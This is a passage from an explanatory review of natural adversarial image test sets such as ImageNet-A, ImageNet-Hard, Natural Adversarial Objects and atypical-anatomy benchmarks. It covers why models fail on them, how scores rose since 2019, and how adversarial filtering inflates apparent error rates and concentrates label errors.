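ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 therefore score no better than random guessing. Taesiri and colleagues give the random baseline as 100%, apparently by multiplying 324 by 1/200 and capping the result. They acknowledge that the models trained only on ImageNet score well below it.

Results with fewer attempts are more informative. With the 36 most useful versions, ResNet-50 reached 55.68% and CLIP 97.16%, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing. But the team used the correct labels to choose those versions, so a deployed system could not make the same choice.

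A simple fixed rule avoids most of this problem. Enlarging each picture and keeping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, and zooming to the centre brought ViT-B/32 to 24.69%. The objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the middle, and Taesiri and colleagues warn that a new model could improve its score by learning to zoom there rather than by recognizing unusual objects better. The rule didn't help CLIP, which seems to need some background around an object.

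Framing accounts for more of the difficulty for some models than for others. For the ImageNet-trained classifiers, the hand-cropping results suggest that most errors involve objects they would misclassify even with the clutter removed. CLIP, which was trained on a far larger and more varied set of internet images, could identify nearly every object in ImageNet-A in at least one framing, so its remaining errors there have more to do with finding the right view.

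To find pictures that are hard in any framing, Taesiri and colleagues collected those from ImageNet-A and several other sets that CLIP got wrong in all 324 versions. After cleaning, their ImageNet-Hard set had 10,980 pictures, and the best classifier they tested scored 39.00%. A language model compared each of that classifier's wrong labels with the correct one and classified 60.6% of the pairs as distant in meaning, such as "llama" and "plectrum". Many of these errors involved abstract pictures or objects in unusual poses. But the language model was given only the labels, and the team estimates that 14.7% of the set's labels are noisy, so some of these errors may be labelling mistakes.

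### Gaps in the training data

A model may also do badly on a picture because its training set contained few similar ones. Lau and colleagues compared the detector's training set, MSCOCO, with OpenImages, which they treated as a stand-in for all photographs. They used a separate network to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers that tend to be similar for similar pictures, and then reduced each embedding to a point on a two-dimensional map.

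Some regions of the map had many pictures from OpenImages and few from MSCOCO. These regions also had many pictures from Natural Adversarial Objects. In one region, the detector labelled fish as birds, and in others it labelled insects as umbrellas and vans as trucks.

The map suggests that gaps in the training data cause the errors, but it doesn't prove this. The adversarial pictures came from OpenImages, so some would fall where OpenImages and MSCOCO differ even if the gaps caused no errors. Fish and insects were also outside the detector's 80 classes, which could explain some of the errors. A direct test would be to add pictures from the sparse regions to the training data and check whether the errors became less frequent.

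Hendrycks and colleagues changed the training data for classifiers. They trained a ResNet-50 first on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes, and then on the ordinary 1,000 ImageNet classes. This broader training raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 11.41%, but it corrected less than a tenth of the errors. Starting instead with a large collection of scenes, such as rooms and landscapes, gave an accuracy of 1.56%.

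The ResNet-50 still got less than 2% of the remaining pictures right after also being trained on 80% of ImageNet-A. If one common gap had caused most of the errors, about 6,000 examples should probably have helped. The result fits better with many separate gaps, each represented by only a few pictures. ImageNet-A's cap on repeated confusions makes this pattern more likely.

The feeder example shows how more detailed labels can help. "Bird feeder" is a class in ImageNet-21K, so a model trained on it has a better label for a feeder than "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues found that pre-training a ViT-B classifier on ImageNet-21K raised its average score on their test from 0.850 to 0.917. ImageNet-21K also has more pictures, so the extra labels may not account for all of the improvement. Some classes remained strongly affected even after this pre-training, including "flagpole", which the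 classifiers associate with the US flag.

### The usual answer against the visible one

Vision-language models learn from text as well as pictures, so they pick up the usual answer to a question. When the question is how many kidneys a scan shows, the usual answer is "two", which is wrong if the scan shows a horseshoe kidney.

Mayer and colleagues found this pattern in their medical images. Across 25 models, average accuracy fell from 71% on typical anatomy to 28% on atypical anatomy. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. When a hand had extra fingers, they reported five in 74% of cases. Depending on the model, 41% to 95% of the errors matched the textbook answer.

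That last figure needs careful interpretation because, if a question has only two possible answers, such as left and right, every wrong answer about an atypical image is the textbook answer. About two thirds of the medical students' errors on these images also matched the textbook, but the students made far fewer errors than the models.

Changing the prompt gave clearer evidence about the cause. When the team warned eight models that the images might show rare anatomy, seven improved by 4 to 14 percentage points and one got worse by 6. When the team falsely led models to expect atypical anatomy, the models failed on typical images. An expectation stated in the prompt can therefore override what an image shows, in either direction.

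However, the typical and atypical images came from different cases and may have differed in other ways. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has a generated, realistic picture of something familiar, such as a rabbit, and a copy edited to change the number of one part, such as its ears. The background, lighting and viewpoint stayed the same. These pictures are not natural adversarial inputs, but they allow a cleaner test of the cause.

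Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. Human annotators saw each picture for only a few seconds, but their majority answers were right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the edited ones. When the models were wrong about an edited picture, they gave the usual count about 77% of the time. If they had simply had difficulty counting, their wrong answers would have been more widely spread, especially since each multiple-choice question had four options.

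The earlier *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used pictures of 91 kinds of animals with one extra leg. Alzahrani and colleagues also removed parts and found a much stronger bias. The models gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with something missing, compared with 22–36% of those with something added. Missing parts are probably also more common in ordinary photographs, where a three-legged dog is likelier than a five-legged one.

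The team then looked for what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the subject's name was not responsible. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the subject harder to recognize, raised accuracy on edited pictures by 4.3 percentage points. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised it by the same amount, and letting four of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 3.8 points. These results suggest that recognizing the subject causes some of the errors, but each intervention closed only about a tenth of the accuracy gap between ordinary and edited pictures. Blurring is also an imperfect test because a visible leg or feather can still reveal the subject.

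It is less clear whether the models fail to extract the unusual detail or extract it but don't use it. Alzahrani and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The models partly encoded the correct count but gave less weight to the relevant parts of the picture when they answered with the usual number. Increasing that weight reduced the bias. In medical images, Mayer and colleagues found that typical and atypical anatomy had fairly similar embeddings, which may mean that some of the detail is lost earlier. However, their method averaged over the whole image and could have diluted a small abnormality, so they leave the question open.

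## How badly do these images fool models, in 2019 and today?

When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A, ordinary classifiers failed on nearly all of it. DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the images, classified 2.16% of them correctly, and a newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% correctly. Random guessing would give 0.5%. Such classifiers usually score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes.

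The best image models now classify more than 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Accuracy has risen partly because models have improved and partly because of how the team selected the images.

### The early scores

Bigger networks did a little better. ResNet-152, which has about three times as many layers as ResNet-50, scored 6.05%. A ResNet-50 trained first on the much larger ImageNet-21K scored 11.41%. DeiT-base had the highest score in the original tests, 28.2%. It is a vision transformer, which relates all parts of a picture to one another instead of passing small filters over it.

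Altering the training images helped less than improving the model's design. The most effective method, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, reached 7.3% accuracy. Researchers had reported large gains in robustness from some of these methods, but mostly on artificially altered images.

ImageNet-O, the companion set of objects that a classifier has no label for, is scored differently. The team mixed its 2,000 pictures with ordinary ones and ranked them all by the model's confidence, lowest first. The score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 100% if every unknown object comes before every known one and about 16.67% if the order is random. DenseNet-121 scored 16.11% and DeiT-base 24.8%, so confidence was a poor indicator of unfamiliar objects even for the best model tested.

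### Comparison with crafted attacks

DenseNet-121 misclassified 97.8% of ImageNet-A, an error rate similar to that caused by a standard crafted attack. In the 2014 test described earlier, the fast gradient sign method made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digit images.

These percentages measure different things. The attack starts with pictures that the network mostly classifies correctly and changes them to cause errors, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues searched for pictures that a network already misclassified.

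The photographs do compare well with crafted examples on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a study of 18 classifiers in which most crafted examples fooled only models from the same family as the one used to make them. The ImageNet-A photographs were selected using only ResNet-50s, but they fooled every model family the team tested, including vision transformers.

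DenseNet-121 scored only 2% on ImageNet-A, so it must share many weak spots with ResNet-50. If the two classifiers' errors had been unrelated, DenseNet-121 should have got most of the pictures right, unless they were hard for some other reason. A few have wrong labels and others are difficult even for people, but these can hardly explain such a low score. This overlap was not inevitable, since in language tests a weaker model can sometimes answer questions that a stronger one gets wrong.

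### The knee at ResNet-50

The early scores also depend heavily on how accurate a model is compared with the filter model, ResNet-50. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted the accuracy of 204 ImageNet models on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes. The plot bends sharply at ResNet-50's level. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ordinary pictures comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

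A simplified example shows why filtering produces a knee. Suppose a filter model misclassifies 1,000 of 10,000 photographs, and those 1,000 become the test set. Suppose also that the same photographs are hard for every model, so a weaker model misclassifies all 1,000 plus some others, while a stronger model misclassifies only some of the 1,000.

- A weaker model that makes 1,200 mistakes scores zero on the test set.
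- A stronger model that makes 900 mistakes gets 100 of the 1,000 right and scores 10%.

The stronger model is 91% accurate on all 10,000 photographs, one point more than the filter model, but it scores ten points higher on the test set. The mistakes of real models don't overlap this neatly, and ImageNet-A's photographs didn't come from ImageNet. Still, the example gives a slope close to the one Taori and colleagues measured.

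DenseNet-121 is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which puts it on the flat part of the curve, where higher ImageNet accuracy brings little improvement on these images. Its 2% accuracy on them is therefore typical of models at its level, but a poor guide to how a somewhat better model would do.

The knee also affects how to interpret the gains from better network designs. Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet-50, scored 14.59% on ImageNet-A, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better designs were a promising route to robustness. But at a rate of eight points on ImageNet-A for each point on ordinary pictures, a gain of about 1.5 points on ordinary pictures would be enough to produce that improvement. Taori and colleagues found that new designs generally did little better on shifted data than their ordinary accuracy predicted.

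Progress was slower on unfiltered test sets such as ImageNetV2, which researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models lose less accuracy on it than on ImageNet-A. In the best case that Taori and colleagues report, a model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted from its ordinary accuracy.

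Taori and colleagues point to a similar episode in language research. Swag is an adversarially filtered test of common sense in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a described scene. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new language model called BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues take both cases as evidence that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the kinds of model that existed when the tests were made.

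Researchers can also filter again with a stronger model, as Taesiri and colleagues did with CLIP to build ImageNet-Hard.

### Scores on ImageNet-A since 2021

ImageNet-A stayed difficult for longer than Swag, but most of the rise in accuracy took only about three years. CLIP, released in 2021, scored 71.28% in tests by Taesiri and colleagues. CoCa, a Google model from 2022, reached 90.2%. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reported 92.6% for the largest PE-core model, compared with 90.5% for its closest rival, SigLIP 2.

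These are zero-shot scores, which means nobody trained the model specifically to sort pictures into ImageNet's classes. It compares each picture with a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and chooses the class whose text fits best.

*DINOv3* (2025) compares models with a linear probe instead. Researchers leave the image model unchanged and train a simple classifier on its output, using ordinary ImageNet pictures and labels. On ImageNet-A, PE-core scored 89.0%, DINOv3 86.9%, SigLIP 2 84.6% and the older DINOv2 81.7%.

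| Date | Model | Test set | Model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | DenseNet-121 | ImageNet-A | 2.16% | about 90% (estimate) |
| 2019–2021 | ResNet-152 | ImageNet-A | 6.05% | about 90% (estimate) |
| 2019–2021 | ResNet-50 with ImageNet-21K | ImageNet-A | 11.41% | about 90% (estimate) |
| 2019–2021 | DeiT-base | ImageNet-A | 28.2% | about 90% (estimate) |
| 2022 | CoCa, zero-shot | ImageNet-A | 90.2% | about 90% (estimate) |
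| April 2025 | PE-core, zero-shot | ImageNet-A | 92.6% | about 90% (estimate) |
| August 2025 | DINOv3, linear probe | ImageNet-A | 86.9% | about 90% (estimate) |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | AdversarialAnatomyBench, atypical images | 43.9% | 83.0% (medical students) |

PE-core's 92.6% is higher than the human estimate, but that estimate is too rough to show that the model recognizes these objects better than people do. Some labels are wrong, so even a perfect observer would score below 100%. The slow progress since 2022 may mean that the best models are close to the highest score the labels allow.

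PE-core also scored higher on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet, where it got 85.4%. This doesn't mean the adversarial pictures are easier, because the ordinary test uses all 1,000 classes, including many very similar classes that ImageNet-A leaves out.

Accuracy also depends on the type of test. With the linear probe, PE-core's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose from 85.4% to 89.3%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 92.6% to 89.0%. One plausible reason is that the probe was trained on ImageNet's own pictures and learned clues that work only there.

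Model size still makes a large difference. The smallest PE-core, whose image network has about a twentieth as many parameters as the largest's, scored 62.4% on ImageNet-A. The largest made about 80% fewer errors than the smallest on ImageNet-A and 58% fewer on ObjectNet, an unfiltered set of objects photographed in varied settings, but only 30% fewer on ImageNetV2. The steep progress that Taori and colleagues saw on ImageNet-A, the filtered set, has continued, but the ObjectNet results show that accuracy can also rise quickly on an unfiltered set. ImageNetV2's very similar classes probably explain some of its smaller improvement.

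Models with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures can differ considerably in how often these pictures fool them. In the linear-probe comparison, a model called AIMv2 scored slightly higher than DINOv2 on ordinary pictures, at 87.9% against 87.3%, but scored 74.5% on ImageNet-A against DINOv2's 81.7%.

### An audit of 22 models

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the image sizes, the text for each class and the scoring may differ. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models under one protocol. For classification, it used the same text template for every class and compared versions of CLIP with versions of SigLIP 2.

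SigLIP 2 was the most accurate overall. Robust CLIP, a group of CLIP models with extra training to resist crafted attacks, had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-A. It scored 34.17%, below ordinary CLIP and far below the best scores of 2025. A recent model can still misclassify about two thirds of the set, depending on its training.

The audit also tested the models on outlining the object and on answering questions that GPT-4o had generated about the pictures. SigLIP 2 was again the most reliable. BLIP-2, which the team left out of the classification test, was particularly poor at outlining objects in ImageNet-A. Heatmaps for CLIP and BLIP-2 were diffuse in cluttered scenes, while those for SigLIP 2 stayed closer to the object.

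The audit tested the models under a common protocol, but they differ in size and training data, so it can't show which feature of SigLIP 2 made the difference. Its overall ranking also covers more than natural adversarial inputs, because Jia and colleagues included pictures with misleading words added and generated pictures whose descriptions they had optimised to cause errors. Of their adversarial image sets, only ImageNet-A meets the four conditions.

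### Medical images

Vision-language models did much worse on the medical set, whose images Mayer and colleagues chose for their rarity rather than for any model's errors. GPT-5 scored highest on atypical anatomy, at 43.9%, followed by Llama 4 Maverick at 40.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 40.0%. There were only 100 atypical images, so these differences are too small to rank the models. The three medical students scored between 81% and 86%.

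Good performance on typical anatomy did not carry over to atypical anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 89.9% of the typical images right, close to the students' 91.2%, but only 25.0% of the atypical ones. Model size made little difference on atypical images. Across the Qwen3-VL family, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.0% on typical images but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical ones.

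Giving three leading models more time to reason changed their accuracy on atypical images by no more than 4 percentage points. MedGemma 4B, a version of Gemma 3 4B with medical training, scored far higher than Gemma on typical anatomy (69.9% against 43.9%) but slightly lower on atypical anatomy (33.0% against 37.0%).

Leading models also rarely answered "Unsure" when Mayer and colleagues gave them that option, choosing it for an average of 2.5% of atypical images and 3.1% of typical ones. Asking the models whether anything in an image was atypical didn't help much, because they called most images atypical, including most of the typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained its answers best, but it identified the relevant abnormality in only 34.1% of the atypical images it flagged.

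The contrast with ImageNet-A fits the explanation of the knee. A set filtered with one old model becomes easier as soon as models improve on that model's mistakes. A set of rare anatomy doesn't automatically become easier in this way, because a model can improve on typical patients without improving on rare ones. But the two sets also differ in subject and task, so the selection method may not be the main reason for the contrast. All the leading models in this comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

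### Did later models learn the test?

The rise in scores on ImageNet-A might partly reflect later models' training data. PE-core was trained on 5.4 billion web images with accompanying text, and ImageNet-A's photographs also came from public websites.

A model may have learned from many similar pictures, such as dragonflies on gravel or stingrays in murky water, so fewer of ImageNet-A's scenes are new to it. This is a real improvement, and it agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that more varied training data was the only method that helped across several kinds of natural shift. But the improvement may not extend to things that are rare on the web, and the results on atypical anatomy are consistent with that limit.

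A model's training data may also include the test photographs, perhaps with the tags that supplied their labels. In that case, a high score would partly reflect memorization. The fact that PE-core's score depends on model size doesn't rule this out, because larger models also memorize more.

DINOv3 provides better evidence that memorized labels don't explain the high scores. It was trained on images without text, so it could not have learned which tag belonged to which photograph. The classifier added for the linear probe was trained only on ordinary ImageNet labels. DINOv3 still scored 86.9%, about two points below PE-core on the same test. Its training images could have included some of the test photographs without their tags, which might have helped it a little.

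Training on videos also raised PE-core's score. The version trained only on still images scored 91.2%, and further training that included 22 million videos with generated captions brought it to 92.6%. Its score on ObjectNet rose by a similar amount, from 87.1% to 88.2%. Copies of ImageNet-A's photographs in the training data probably didn't cause the gain on ImageNet-A, though they could have contributed to the 91.2%.

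Exposure to test images doesn't guarantee a good score. Mayer and colleagues took their images from public collections and acknowledge that some models may have trained on them. They therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how well the models would do with unseen images, and the models still did badly.

Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on it. *Perception Encoder* reports ImageNet-A accuracy for successive amounts of video data, and a team that repeatedly keeps whichever version scores best will come to favour choices that suit that set. To check for both memorisation and tuning, researchers could collect pictures taken after the models finished training, filter them with the original ResNet-50s and have people review them as before. If the best models also scored about 90% on those, neither could explain much of the rise.

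## Does filtering make such inputs look more common than they are?

Filtering makes these inputs look far more common than they are if a reader mistakes a model's score on a filtered set for its everyday failure rate. DenseNet-121 misclassified about 98% of ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs selected in a search for failures. Classifiers of its kind get most ordinary pictures of the same classes right. Some collectors published how many photographs they started with. Those counts indicate prevalence better than any score, though they leave out some real failures and include some false ones.

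### What a score on a filtered set measures

A filter model scores zero on the set of its own mistakes whether it errs on 0.1% of all photographs or on 50%. Collectors often trim a set to a manageable size, so the number of photographs in it may not indicate the model's error rate either.

A second model, B, can score above zero. Its score shows how far B's mistakes overlap with A's, which is only one part of B's overall error rate:

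P(B wrong) = P(B wrong | A wrong) × P(A wrong) + P(B wrong | A right) × P(A right)

The vertical bar means "given that". A filtered set gives an estimate of P(B wrong | A wrong) and of nothing else in the equation. Suppose A errs on 10% of photographs, and B errs on 98% of those and on 2% of the rest:

0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.098 + 0.018 = 0.116

B gets 98% of the filtered set wrong but only 11.6% of all the photographs. In the table, the 98% and the 2% stay fixed and only A's error rate changes.

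| A's error rate on all photographs | B's error rate on the filtered set | B's error rate on all photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 98% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 98% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 98% | 50.0% |

A model that scores 2% on a filtered set could fail rarely or half the time on unfiltered images.

Filtering can also hide failures. When A gets 10% of photographs wrong, the photographs that A gets right but B gets wrong make up 1.8% of all photographs and about a sixth of B's mistakes. The filter excludes all of these from the set.

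ImageNet-A doesn't fit this simple case because its collectors kept only images that both filter models got wrong in every crop. Another model is probably more likely to fail on these images than on the average image that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. If so, putting DenseNet-121's 98% into the equation would overstate its error rate, even if the other terms were correct.

### How many photographs survived

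Hendrycks and colleagues give the counts for one of their 200 classes, dragonflies, while Lau and colleagues give them for all of Natural Adversarial Objects.

| Set | Stage | Photographs left | Share of the starting pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, dragonflies | Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| | Left after the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| | Shortlisted after the cap on repeated confusions | 1,452 | 1.8% |
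| | Chosen by hand | 80 | 0.1% |
| Natural Adversarial Objects | OpenImages training photographs | about 1.9 million | 100% |
| | At least one apparent high-confidence error | 43,860 | 2.3% |
| | Kept after human checks | 7,934 | 0.42% |

The dragonfly shares range from 11.0% down to 0.1%. The 0.1% figure is far too low as an estimate for that pool. The cap on repeated confusions removed 7,473 pictures, or 84% of those that the filter had left. It discards surplus examples of the most frequent confusions, which contribute most to prevalence. The number of pictures picked in the last step depended on how much time the students had. If they had picked another 300, the final share would have risen to nearly 0.5% with the same photographs and models.

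The filter's ten-crop rule and 15% cutoff also discard real failures. Restricting the models to 200 answers further reduces how many images pass. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used one ResNet-50 to apply ImageNet-A's rule to the 10,000 ordinary ImageNet validation images from the same 200 classes. The rule kept 2.3% of them, compared with 6.9% when the model could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

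Other features of the procedure raise the count. The 2.3% from Guo's test is about a fifth of the 11.0% for dragonflies, even though the original filter also used a second model and should have been stricter. Dragonflies may simply be a hard class, but the photographs also came from a different source. People who post wildlife pictures on iNaturalist often want a record of what they saw, and a picture of a small insect among reeds is enough for that. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that ImageNet's pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups. Prevalence for the same model can therefore be high on one source and low on another, and neither figure necessarily matches the prevalence in images from a security camera or a phone.

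The counts for Natural Adversarial Objects have similar problems. The confidence threshold, the decision not to collect missed objects and the removal of partly hidden ones all lower the 0.42% figure. However, the pool contains many objects that the detector has no label for, which raises it. A detector shown mostly people, cars and chairs would have fewer chances to label a shark "airplane".

The rate also depends on whether it is measured per photograph or per labelled box. OpenImages has about 15.8 million labelled boxes in its 1.9 million photographs, or roughly eight per photograph. The 7,934 confirmed photographs amount to one for every 240 photographs in the pool, or one for every 2,000 labelled boxes.

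The true prevalence could be higher than both 0.1% and 0.42%, because the collectors discarded many true cases. It could also be lower than both for photographs in general, because the source may be unusually hard and the reviewers may have missed some mislabelled pictures.

Collectors could get a usable estimate of prevalence by drawing a random sample of the pictures left by the filter, before any cap, and having people judge every picture in the sample. Prevalence in the original pool is roughly the share of pictures that the filter left multiplied by the share of the sample that people confirmed. If reviewers had examined a random 200 of the 8,925 dragonfly pictures left by the filter and confirmed 100, the estimate would have been 11.0% × 0.5, or 5.5% of the original pool. This estimate would still miss failures that the filter had dropped, but it would not depend on how long the students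 could spend reviewing pictures.

### Wrong labels collect among the rejects

Filtering can't tell a model's real mistakes from correct answers that a wrong label turns into errors, so it keeps both.

Suppose 1% of the pictures in a pool are mislabelled and each of these counts as an error. A model that errs on 10% of the correctly labelled pictures will appear to fail on 10.9% of the pool (1% + 9.9%), and mislabelled pictures will make up 9% of those apparent failures. That share rises to about half if the model errs on only 1% of the correctly labelled pictures, and to 91% if it errs on 0.1%. More accurate filter models therefore produce sets with a larger share of wrong labels, unless people check the pictures afterwards.

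Guo writes the relation as

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the pool, f is the share of pictures that survive the filter, c is the share of mislabelled pictures that survive, and θ is the share of survivors with a wrong label. Filtering raises the share of wrong labels whenever mislabelled pictures survive more often than pictures do on average (c > f).

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which two separate groups have relabelled. By the relabelling that Guo treats as primary, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. One ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures, and 28% of those have wrong labels. These figures imply that c is about 0.63, so the model's prediction matched the wrong label in more than a third of the mislabelled cases. This is unsurprising if its training labels contained similar mistakes. The simple calculation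 above counted every wrong label as an error, so it is a little too pessimistic in this respect.

Guo then found 1,892 pictures that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those that could be judged, 61% had wrong labels. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier might have predicted one of the others. Only 204 pictures showed a single, correctly labelled object, so counting all 1,892 as hard pictures would overstate their number about ninefold.

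The two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of the pictures, so these percentages are approximate. Under the other relabelling, 15.7% of all labels are wrong, compared with 69% of labels on the pictures that every model misclassified, so wrong labels are concentrated in those pictures under either relabelling.

In CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, about 0.8% of the test labels differ from the answer most people give. Guo's strictest filters, built from classifiers that rarely err, left between 13 and 36 pictures, about half of them mislabelled.

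Researchers use similar filtering to find wrong labels. Confident learning flags pictures whose labels a model rejects, so it starts from much the same material as an adversarial filter. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), experts found that every type of label problem was significantly more common among flagged ImageNet pictures than among unflagged ones. The unflagged pictures also had label errors, and including them raised the team's estimate of label errors in the validation set from 6% to nearly 20%.

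How many label errors reach a published set depends on the human review. When Guo applied ImageNet-A's rule alone to ordinary validation pictures, 24.1% of the pictures it kept had wrong labels, nearly four times the 6.5% rate among all pictures in those classes. One annotator, who saw no model's output, checked 200 pictures from the published ImageNet-A and reached a decision on 140, of which 10% had wrong labels. That is no higher than ImageNet's overall rate, probably because people spent months selecting the pictures by hand.

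The same check raises doubt about whether people find the pictures easy. The annotator marked 60 of the 200 as unclear, but only one of 30 ordinary ImageNet pictures included for comparison. Both relabellings agreed on those 30, so they were probably easier than average, and the annotator, a single volunteer, may have been unsure about the classes rather than the pictures. Still, marking 30% as unclear is hard to reconcile with the collectors' estimate that people would classify about 90% of the set correctly.

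ImageNet-Hard, which Taesiri and colleagues filtered with CLIP and then cleaned, did worse. About half of its images come from ImageNet. Of those Guo could judge, 32% have no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers, according to the primary relabelling. Similarly, ImageNet-O's images are supposed to contain nothing from the ordinary ImageNet classes, but Guo cites an inspection that found such objects in 20% of them, which a classifier could confidently name without being wrong.

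Wrong labels can distort a score less than you would expect from how many there are. On the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, about half of the best model's apparent errors were on pictures whose accepted answers were all wrong. When Guo accepted the corrected answers alongside the old ones, the model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. But the model had also been marked correct for some answers that matched wrong labels. With only the corrected answers accepted, its accuracy on the pictures that contained an ImageNet object rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Most of these pictures remain difficult after correction, at least for the models Guo tested.

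### The filter model does worse than its rivals

A filtered set consists of one model's mistakes, so it is likely to be harder for that model than for others. The results for object detectors suggest how much harder it can be. The table gives mean average precision for the seven detectors that Lau and colleagues tested. The last column leaves out false boxes around objects outside the 80 classes.

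| Detector | Ordinary MSCOCO pictures | Natural Adversarial Objects | Score lost | Natural Adversarial Objects, listed classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 36.3% | 22.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 69.7% | 17.5 |
| Mask RCNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 59.9% | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 71.7% | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 70.6% | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 69.6% | 29.6 |
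| EfficientDet-D7 (filter model) | 53.4 | 13.6 | 74.5% | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7, the model used for filtering, lost 74.5% of its score on Natural Adversarial Objects. Faster RCNN lost 36.3%, but it is a poor comparison because its score on ordinary pictures was much lower. Its score on listed classes was even slightly higher than on ordinary pictures. EfficientDet-D4, a smaller version of D7, is a fairer comparison, and it lost 69.6%. D7 scores four points higher than D4 on ordinary pictures but lower on Natural Adversarial Objects by either way of scoring. Filtering with D7 therefore seems to have lowered its score, but by less than the comparison with Faster RCNN suggests. It may also have lowered D4's score, since related models tend to make related mistakes.

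Lau and colleagues concluded that recent detectors were no more robust than older ones, partly because EfficientDet-D7 did about as well as Faster RCNN on their set. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because they had chosen the pictures to defeat D7. Among the six detectors not used for filtering, the two that score best on ordinary pictures also score best on listed classes.

A cleaner test would use each model in turn as the filter. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, did this with 18 language models and four tests of reading and common sense. Their method converts each question into the filter model's internal representation and trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of the training questions. It then removes the test questions that enough of the classifiers answer correctly.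 The team ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions.

Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, and no model rose. Because the models took turns as the filter, their general ability can't explain the pattern. In a separate test, people wrote questions to make one model, RoBERTa-large, fail. It scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored near chance.

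Stronger filter models also lowered all models' scores. On one test, where most models score between 80% and 90%, filtering with the strongest model left no model above 45%. The rankings of the other models became unstable too. Phang and colleagues note that some instability is expected, because when scores are crowded between 35% and 45%, a few changed answers can alter the ranking. The original annotators had also agreed less often on the surviving questions, which may reflect ambiguity, mislabelling or genuine difficulty. The team advises against using the filter model to measure the finished set's difficulty.

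Little of ImageNet-A's difficulty seems specific to the exact models used to filter its images, since a newly trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 did almost as badly.

### Selection by a noisy measurement

A test set can be harder than intended even if nobody chooses its images based on a model's mistakes. ImageNetV2 was supposed to be as difficult as ImageNet's validation set, yet models score 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. This seemed to show that models often fail on new, ordinary photographs.

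The collectors asked about ten annotators per picture and tried to choose Flickr photographs whose selection frequencies, the share of annotators who pick a picture as showing its labelled class, were distributed like ImageNet's. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that chance variation in the measured frequencies makes such a match misleading.

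They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. The chosen fair coins look just like the rigged ones on those ten flips, but they should land heads only about half the time on the next ten.

Flickr candidates resemble the fair coins. Most had not passed any earlier screening, so a candidate with a high selection frequency is more likely to owe it to a few generous annotators than an ImageNet picture with the same figure. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues found that the matched set is a mixture. With n annotators per picture, the proportion that resembles ImageNet is

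n / (n + α + β)

and the rest resembles the unscreened candidates. The numbers α and β describe how selection frequencies are spread among the candidates. If both are 2, a value the team uses for illustration, ten annotators give a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the raw pool. Forty annotators would bring the first share to 91%.

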